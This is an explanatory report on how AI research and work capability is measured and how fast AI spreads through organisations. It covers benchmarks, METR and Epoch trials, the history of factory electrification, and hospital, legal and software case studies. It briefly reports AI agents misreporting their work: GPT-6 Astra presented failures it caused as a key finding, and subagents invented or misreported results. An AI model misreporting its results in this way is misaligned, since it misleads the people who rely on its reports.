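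They also looked for new ideas. None of the 540 final submissions from 18 models contained a component that was missing from the published literature. None of the experts' submissions did either; most of them combined known methods, and a few altered one. Since people did well on these problems without inventing anything, the test provides little evidence about whether models could invent something new.

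The experts kept one clear advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest of the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

### A set score and an open question

The results of the two tests differ partly because Opus 5.5 is a newer and better model than Opus 4.8. But Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, and its multiplier of 0.84 was statistically indistinguishable from the best human attempts. The model behind the two rejected papers can therefore choose experiments about as well as good researchers when somebody has told it exactly what to improve.

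This makes the kind of task the more likely explanation, though the evidence comes from only two papers. An agent with a score to improve can see when it has stopped making progress. On an open question, it has to decide what counts as an answer, and it can settle for a poor one without any score falling. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation directly by hiding the scoring rule on four of their problems, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant, and it overstates the model's disadvantage because the experts could see their scores.

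TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic tests this separately with TASTE, which uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

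How much these weaknesses matter depends on how much of AI development is open-ended, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If Patel is right that companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model, much of the work is closer to TasteVal. People can also choose the questions and leave the experiments to agents. A company that worked this way could speed up considerably but would still need its researchers, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic.

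### Work that somebody has to accept

Outside research, the usual standard is whether an employer or client would accept the work. Epoch AI applied this standard to its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. In the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It graded the results against the requirements it would use for an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

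Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

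Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about equally on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The eleven tasks all came from one small research organisation, so they don't represent the whole economy, and the pass mark is strict. Work that meets four-fifths of the requirements may save a person hours, or it may take longer to repair than to redo. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher who tried to automate his own job in February judged that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked passable on the surface but had so many faults that he would rather rewrite it from scratch. He gave AI a 5% chance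 of managing that task by the end of 2026, and 50% by about the end of 2028.

In programming, automated tests are an inexpensive substitute for human judgement of new code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes real problems from open-source software and counts a solution as correct if it passes the tests. According to METR's *Notes*, a March 2026 study asked maintainers of such software whether they would accept AI agents' solutions into their projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the tests. At that rate, an agent that scores 70% on the benchmark produces usable code for about 35% of the problems. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, or break something the tests do not cover.

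METR adds that the agents had no human feedback. When a maintainer rejects a human contributor's code, the contributor can usually revise and resubmit it, and many of the agents' solutions might have needed only small changes. The study therefore measures how much test results overstate the amount of finished work, but it does not set a limit on what agents could do with a reviewer's help.

### Developers with and without AI

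Tests of AI working alone don't measure how much it helps a person. METR measured this in a 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers did real tasks on software they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took longer with AI than without it, but afterwards they believed it had made them faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date because it concerned models from early 2025, but the developers' mistake about the slowdown is still a reason to distrust surveys like Anthropic's.

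METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the follow-up, whose data suggest that newer models do make developers materially faster. But AI had become useful enough by then to make the experiment unreliable. Some developers refused to join, and others took part but withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds those five, the trial will show no effect. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

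Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time per task no longer measured their output. A developer who takes an hour to do a task by hand might supervise three agents that each take two hours per task, and so finish three tasks in the time two would have taken. A trial that timed each task would record a slowdown, even though output had risen by 50%.

### Reliability over many steps

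An AI system may be able to do a task when things go well without doing it consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Stephan Rabanser in February 2026, call this the capability-reliability gap. The gap grows with the length of the work. If a job has 50 independent steps that each succeed 98% of the time, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
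|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% halves the error rate, which roughly doubles the length of job that the system can finish at any given overall rate of success. The chance of finishing drops to one half after about 34 steps at 98% and about 69 steps at 99%.

Real failures are rarely independent, because an agent that misunderstands an assignment may get nearly every step wrong. If all the failures fell in the same 2% of jobs, the other 98% would succeed however long they were. The 36% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any real agent.

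A system is also much more likely to finish a long task if it can find and repair its own mistakes. If it fixes nine errors out of ten before they do any harm, the failure rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 36% to 90%. If it fixes only half of them, the failure rate falls to 1% and the chance of finishing is 61%. In mathematics and programming, proof checkers and software tests make many errors easy to find.

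Elsewhere the agent or a person has to do the checking. In their own reliability tests, Kirgis and colleagues found that current models succeed more often than earlier ones but are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded. Their two research projects also show that an agent may not be able to fix an error once it has been found. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught and corrected every case. But when the AI reviewers pointed out that the research design itself was weak, the agent had no better design to offer, so the fault stayed in the paper.

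A person can do the missing checks, but then their time becomes the bottleneck, as Anthropic's engineers found when they had to review what Claude wrote. If an agent finishes 90% of its jobs but gives no sign of which ones have failed, somebody still has to check them all.

### How quickly results expire

The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 paid jobs from a freelance platform that took people 29 hours on average. Specialists judge whether the AI's work is as good as the freelancer's. When the test began in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the jobs. By mid-2026 the best system still completed less than 5%, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reported that the rate had barely changed.

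The record reached 15.8% in July and 41.3% by 10 November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Fable 5.2 set the November record; its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%. The Center for AI Safety describes the trend as a doubling every three months. That pace cannot continue, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%, and the test leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months. But the best model now scores at least eight times the mid-2026 figure. Performance on OpenAI's internal research tasks also improved, though more slowly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

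New tests keep producing low scores, partly because benchmark makers look for tasks that current models fail. A test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. The best model scores just 12% on GDPx, a benchmark of work in fields such as chip design, law and finance (Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). Benchmark makers also tend to drop tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An organisation could therefore keep reporting that AI fails all of its test tasks while gradually handing its work over to AI.

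Descriptions of how AI fails have so far stayed accurate for longer than the scores. In August, Opus 4.8 settled on an approach too early and gave minor criticisms as much weight as fatal ones. In November, Hong found that much stronger models still relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the shadow evaluations with models of that strength. Kirgis and colleagues plan one with newer models and more papers, but they could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, in the summer because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

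## How earlier technologies spread, and whether AI differs

Even when a model can do a job in a test, the people who do that job still have to get access to it and change how they work. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that this will take decades. They base the forecast largely on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are used in most parts of the economy.

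### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread that follows.

Invention can slow down when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expect AI's benefits and harms to come mainly from its use.

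Innovation is slow where a product has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero mastered chess after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, which developers used to improve the cars further. But this took more than two decades, because developers had to show that each version was safe before putting many cars on the road. Much of a firm's knowledge is also in its employees' heads, and firms dislike sharing data, so AI may have to learn a complex job separately in each industry or even each company.

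Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits, even if a company gives everyone a new product on the same day. New technology spreads most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

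"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" in a sense that includes electricity and the internet, so a normal technology can still have major effects. The paper applies the term to today's AI, predicts that it will still fit in the near future, and recommends treating AI as a tool that people can and should control. The framework is therefore compatible with AI being very useful, but evidence that whole industries had reorganised around AI within two or three years would count against it.

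### One large motor, then many small ones

The best-known historical case is the electrification of American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how, before electrification, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts all ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory.

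When manufacturers began buying electric motors in the 1880s, they mostly used them to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and pulleys. This change gained little because power was a small part of production costs, with fuel making up only 0.5–3%. Even the next arrangement, in which a separate motor turned a short shaft for each group of machines, typically saved only 20–25% of the coal, or less than 1% of production costs.

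The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Removing the overhead belts made room for travelling cranes and better lighting, and a firm could extend its building without rehanging the shafts. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports came from early adopters speaking at engineers' meetings, so they probably overrepresent successes.

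Devine's figures show how long the change took.

| Decade | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machines | Growth in factory output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | from under 5% to 25% | 14% |
| 1909–1919 | from 25% to 53% | 12% |
| 1919–1929 | from 53% to 78% | 72% |

The economist Paul David made this history a standard argument for patience with new technology. David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 could have said that dynamos (electric generators) were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes a passage in which David blames the delay on slow electrification. Electrification was slow, he argues, because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines around motors, and power companies had to extend their supply.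 In 1905 Detroit Edison was lending motors to manufacturers and installing them free of charge, because buying a motor did not automatically make a factory more productive.

Economists attribute between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to electricity, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025). Damron also examined the records of individual cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Output per worker rose by about 10% in mills that electrified, relative to mills that did not. Extra machinery and power explained little of this gain, and mills that ran on electricity alone did much better than those that also kept steam or water power. Damron concludes that reorganisation was important, although the records do not show how the mills arranged their machines.

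*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compares industries across American counties from 1890 to 1940. Within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant, productivity in energy-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900, and those industries had changed their equipment and mix of workers within ten years of electricity's arrival. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long lag. Much of the national delay therefore seems to have come from waiting for cheap power, not from factories needing forty years to learn how to use it.

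Noah Smith generalises from this on Noahpinion, arguing that once a technology becomes useful enough to adopt in a particular place, the gains there come very quickly and are soon over. Fiszbein and colleagues relied mainly on censuses ten years apart, so "quickly" here could mean up to a decade. That is shorter than David's forty years but longer than the months in AI 2027. The local jumps happen at different dates, so they add up to a smooth national curve. AI could produce a steeper curve, because a single new model can become good enough for many kinds of work at once, whereas power lines reached one district after another.

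### Computers and investment that nobody counts

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this Solow's paradox. From 1988 to 1996 American output per hour grew by 0.83% a year, more than two percentage points below its pace between 1950 and 1972. Growth didn't pick up until the late 1990s.

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) lists three explanations for why computers had shown so little effect on measured productivity: statisticians were missing the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the change was real but slow. He favoured the third while accepting some of the first. Companies had bought personal computers to improve whatever was easiest to change in a single office, and used many of them as terminals for the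 old mainframe. Employees made more attractive reports and slides, but company procedures stayed the same, much as factories had first used electric motors to turn their old shafts. Some benefits, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour, did not appear in the output figures.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modelled part of this argument in *The Productivity J-Curve*. If a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around new software, and the other 90 produce as much as before, output falls by 10%. Hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10%. The ten have produced valuable new procedures and trained staff, but national accounts mostly do not count these as investment. When everyone returns to ordinary work and output rises, statisticians credit the whole rise to productivity, although part of it is the return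 on that earlier effort. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

Counting hidden investment related to computers raises the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. In the 2018 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the correction at 11.3% for the end of 2004. The increase in the correction between those dates adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, which is worthwhile but too small to mean that official figures missed a boom. The researchers found that AI's effect was still small in 2018, though growing.

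The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI over weak early statistics, but it is not evidence that large gains will follow. A firm that reorganises around a disappointing tool goes through the same dip. David made a similar point about "blind alleys", in which companies spend heavily on methods they later abandon.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

To use electricity, a factory owner in 1900 needed a power supply, motors and often new machines. An office worker can use AI on a phone or computer they already have, and more than a billion people do. The obstacle that Fiszbein and colleagues found most important is therefore largely absent. The price of AI has also fallen much faster. By David's figures, the real price of electric power fell by about 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, and by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of running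 a model of a given quality halves every 3.6 months, which would be a fall of about 90% a year.

Unlike an electric motor, AI can also help with its own installation. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, convert old files and teach the staff. This should shorten delays caused by a shortage of programmers or training. It helps less with knowledge that employees have never written down, and managers still have to decide who is responsible for a mistake or whether two departments should merge.

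New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. This happened with electricity too. Devine notes that power companies found it easier to sell to firms that were building new factories than to those that already generated their own power. But a new software company or accounting practice needs much less land, machinery and money than a new factory did. Where customers can switch easily, such firms could take over a market before the incumbents reorganise. That is harder in hospitals, schools and courts, where a newcomer needs licences or public money.

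AI may be harder to absorb than electricity in one respect, because it changes so fast. David thought constant changes in software had kept offices from settling into efficient routines. A firm that redesigned its jobs around the models of early 2025 would probably have had to redesign them again in 2026, so a cautious manager might reasonably wait.

David also warned against reading too much into the history. Between 1899 and 1914, the ratio of the motors that drove individual machines to all mechanical power in factories grew by 26% a year. Computers' share of the services that businesses got from their equipment grew at almost exactly the same rate from 1979 to 1997. David used the match to answer critics who said computers had spread too fast for the comparison to hold. But he thought such resemblances were more likely than not to be coincidences, and that nothing about the later path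 was fixed in advance.

Steam, electricity and computers show a usual pattern of delay, caused partly by money already sunk in old equipment, missing infrastructure, and work that nobody had redesigned. Where any of these causes applies to AI, delay is a sensible forecast. But three cases cannot show that every later technology will follow the pattern, and they are an especially weak guide to AI because it can do some of the redesigning itself.

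### The boldest users and the average user

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, argues that their framework focuses on the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a prediction tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. The essay also notes that in the summer of 2025 an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler", and that millions of people kept asking it factual questions afterwards.

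According to this reply, the most important adopters are the government, the armed forces and the AI companies, which can use a new model without waiting for anyone else. The AI Futures Project adds that a superintelligence built inside an AI company could help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen have no reason to accept this last point, because it assumes that one has already happened.

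The reply also attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to a flaw in how AI learns. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so no law of nature makes it take twenty years, and future AI may need far fewer examples. This is a fair answer to the claim that learning must be slow, but it does not address the time needed to prove that a system is safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per hundred million miles, so showing that a machine has fewer takes an enormous amount of driving, however quickly the machine learned.

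Whether the boldest or the average user matters more depends on the question. One reckless company or ministry could cause a disaster, but national productivity depends on what millions of ordinary workplaces do. The two camps also cite different measures of how far AI has spread.

| Measure | In an electrified factory | In a workplace with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A power line reaches the building | Staff can open an AI tool |
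| Frequency of use | Motors supply a large share of the power | Staff use AI for a large share of their hours or tasks |
| Reorganised work | Each machine has its own motor, in a new layout | Managers have redesigned jobs and procedures around AI |

Both camps discuss an August 2024 survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after the first mass-market product came out. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. The AI Futures Project concludes that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, and that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer did. The figures are compatible, because if two in five workers each use AI for one hour of a 40-hour week, AI is in use for 1% of working hours.

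Hours are an imperfect measure too. The AI Futures Project points out that a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one short session, and that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Agents make the problem worse, since an employee can spend ten minutes giving instructions for work that runs all night. Neither users nor hours show whether a firm has reorganised, and the factories made their largest gains when they reorganised.

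### Normal until strong AGI

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which three AI 2027 authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor to set out what they agreed on. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until then. As AI takes over one task, people will move to another, and something else will limit the speed of the whole process. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, its effects would not be normal at all.

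Some of this agreement follows from the definition, because an AI that could do everything people do could also redesign the workplace, and most of the historical causes of delay would no longer apply. The remaining dispute is over how anyone would get to strong AGI. AI 2027 argues that AI companies will probably build it within a decade by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because AI would have to acquire the missing abilities through long contact with the world. If they are right, slow diffusion would delay strong AGI itself as well as its effects.

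In the statement, both camps also predicted that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The forecast about discovery has already failed, at least in mathematics, where AI produced major new proofs in 2026. The framework depends much more on the forecast about jobs, which could still prove right.

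In a passage that Asterisk reprints, Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence because, they argue, better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement.

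## Case reports from organisations that use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will spread slowly depends on what happens inside ordinary organisations. Suppose a company takes 20 days to approve a new supplier. An analyst spends five days on the supplier's accounts and proposed contract, and the file then goes to the legal, finance and security departments in turn. Each department keeps it for five days, although reading it takes only a few hours. If AI did the analysis instantly and nothing else changed, approval would still take 15 days.

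Most of what people call organisational reality happens in those 15 days. The security department may not have access to the records finance uses. Somebody in the legal department remembers which clause caused a dispute years ago but has never written it down. Each department has to review and sign the file, and whoever signs may be liable if the supplier turns out to be a fraud. A bad approval can damage a career, and nobody gets a bonus for approving a supplier quickly. The departments also have to coordinate, because a change that one wants may need the others' consent.

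The company could instead have all three departments read the file at the same time. It could also require only a single one-day check for the 80% of suppliers who pose little risk.

| Average time to approve a supplier | Analysis takes 5 days | Analysis is instant |
|---|---|---|
| Departments read in turn | 20 days | 15 days |
| Departments read at the same time | 10 days | 5 days |
| Same, with a one-day check for low-risk suppliers | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |

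AI alone saves five days, while having the departments read at the same time saves ten without AI. A company that did both might announce that AI had cut approval from 20 days to five, although most of the saving came from the new procedure. But AI may have made the new procedure practical. If a question from one department means another five days of analysis, the departments have a good reason to take turns, which they lose once a new analysis takes minutes.

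Faster analysis can also lengthen the process. Suppose the analysts used to finish eight files a week and the departments could read ten. If AI lets the analysts finish 16, six unread files pile up every week, and after ten weeks a new file waits six weeks before anyone reads it.

The example suggests some questions to ask when somebody claims that AI has transformed an organisation. Did they time one task or the whole process, and how much of the process did that task take up before AI? Did people do the old checks faster, skip them or fall behind on them? What else did the organisation change, and would that have helped without AI? Who bears the consequences when the result is wrong? Did customers get more of what they wanted, or did the organisation just produce more work?

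### A sepsis alarm and a mammogram reader

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.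 It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why Epic's tool fell short. Epic had developed it on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the tool was trained to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. Singh attributed the problem to Epic's definition of sepsis, which was easy to apply to hospital records but of little use to a doctor, rather than to an error in its analysis.

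Michigan may have been a hard place to test Epic's sepsis model. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of the model have produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that it did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital could not tell from Epic's results, or another hospital's, how well the model would work there.

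Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, this time in line with Epic's own figures. False alarms remained a problem because sepsis is fairly rare. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. When set to catch 60% of them, the alarm went off for 25 patients with sepsis and about 163 without it. A nurse or doctor has to check all 188, so the benefit depends on whether the hospital has assigned someone to do this. The study was not designed to test whether the tool saves lives.

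The sepsis tool only partly fits the idea that hospitals are slow to change. Hospitals quickly adopted the first version, which was a poor tool, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that they commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version in August 2025, three years after Epic had replaced it.

AI has done much better in breast cancer screening. In the usual Swedish procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to that procedure or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the others, with the AI marking suspicious areas.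 Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would appear between screenings, which would suggest that readers had missed them. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the new procedure passed, though it may not have reduced these cancers.

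AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. If each scan normally gets two readings, that is an average of 1.12 readings per scan, so about seven scans in eight had a single reader. The programme saved that time by dropping a reading that AI had made less necessary. A clinic where one radiologist already reads each scan has no second reading to drop. If it adds AI that only marks possible findings, the work may take longer, because a radiologist has to investigate every mark to decide whether it is real, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

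Because the Swedish researchers assigned women at random, their trial is much better evidence of what AI caused than a company's comparison of its results before and after adopting AI. But the full results appeared only in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women enrolled in April 2021, partly because the researchers had to follow everyone for about two years after screening. Any hospital that waits for this kind of evidence will be using AI that is several years old.

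### Why hospitals still want radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Official projections cited in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* show radiology jobs growing by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

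Hinton later said he had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. The economist Christoph Herpfer argues that when AI takes over one or two tasks, doctors spend more time on the rest, and that the job will last until AI can do all of it. This is a reasonable argument that the job will survive, but not that hospitals will employ as many radiologists. If AI did half of radiologists' work and demand stayed the same, hospitals could manage with about half as many.

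Demand has grown, with radiologists' caseloads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because Americans are getting older and partly because AI has made scans cheaper and faster to produce. The law also protects radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if AI missed a tumour. We can therefore infer little from the vacancies about how well AI reads scans. They are good evidence against the idea that a profession disappears as soon as AI can do its best-known task, but a change in the payment rule could quickly change the demand for radiologists.

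Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist, compares his field to the early days of self-driving cars, when each one needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), he says healthcare AI is closer to 2010 than to 2026.

SimonMed (2026), a chain of American imaging centres, announced that reports on X-rays showing a fracture now take under eight hours on average, down from about two days in 2022. AI moves likely fractures to the front of the queue. But reports on X-rays without a fracture also got faster. Reordering a queue can't speed up every report in it, so SimonMed must have changed something else as well, perhaps its staffing or its other software. The announcement does not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of any other changes.

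### Cheaper legal work and the price of winning

Lawyers read and write for a living, so their work looks unusually exposed to AI. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that clients may still gain little, because AI makes outputs such as contracts and motions cheaper, but clients want outcomes such as a settled dispute.

A side's chance of winning a lawsuit depends partly on how good its lawyers are compared with the other side's. If a motion costs $10,000 to prepare and AI cuts this to $2,000, each side can file five times as many motions for the same money. If both do, neither is more likely to win than before, but the judge has five times as many motions to read and the case may take longer. Lawyers who charge by the hour have little reason to file fewer.

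Curl and colleagues see a precedent in discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, which should have made discovery cheaper. But there were also far more documents, and lawyers could demand huge numbers of them or bury the important ones among thousands of others. Large companies' average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced more than 1,000 pages for every page they showed at trial. Both figures come from people with an interest in limiting discovery, and Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence is too weak to establish what effect computers had. The evidence does at least show that costs can stay high after a large improvement in technology.

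Regulation could be a stronger barrier for people who can't afford a lawyer. More than 70% of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, even though responding is not complicated and many of the claims have no merit. New York has a form with boxes to tick, but one box is for "laches", a legal term that few people know. When the charity Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form, it had to go to court over whether this broke the state's ban on practising law without a licence. It won an injunction but lost it on appeal. An AI system that gave the same help would face the same risk.

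The pessimism about costs is also weakest in these cases. A defendant who would otherwise not reply gains a lot from a cheap tool, even if the debt collector has a better one. Estate planning usually involves no opponent. AI could help small law firms without doing any legal work, since a 2017 survey found that their lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on work they could bill. They spent most of the rest finding clients, doing administration and collecting payment.

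Some legal technology companies already use income from corporate clients to fund cheap or free versions of their products. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Tech Opens Potential for Affordable Legal Help* cites Everlaw, which works with about 200 nonprofits, and quotes a former head of a large law firm who fears that AI will widen the gap if only rich clients can pay for the best tools. Curl and colleagues agree that the result depends on choices, and they recommend changing the rules on who may give legal help and how courts handle cases.

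### A million lines in eleven days

Software companies have adopted AI faster than hospitals or law firms, and they have few regulators to satisfy. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI did the rewrite in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of the company's model Claude Fable 5.

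The old program had 535,496 lines. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another corrected it. At first the copies overwrote each other's work, so Sumner changed their instructions. The finished change added about a million lines and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner later found 19 new faults and fixed them all.

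Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year to do the same work. METR's trial with developers found that people are poor at such estimates, but even if this one is far off, the gain is still very big. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing crashes, so AI did not take that year of work from anyone.

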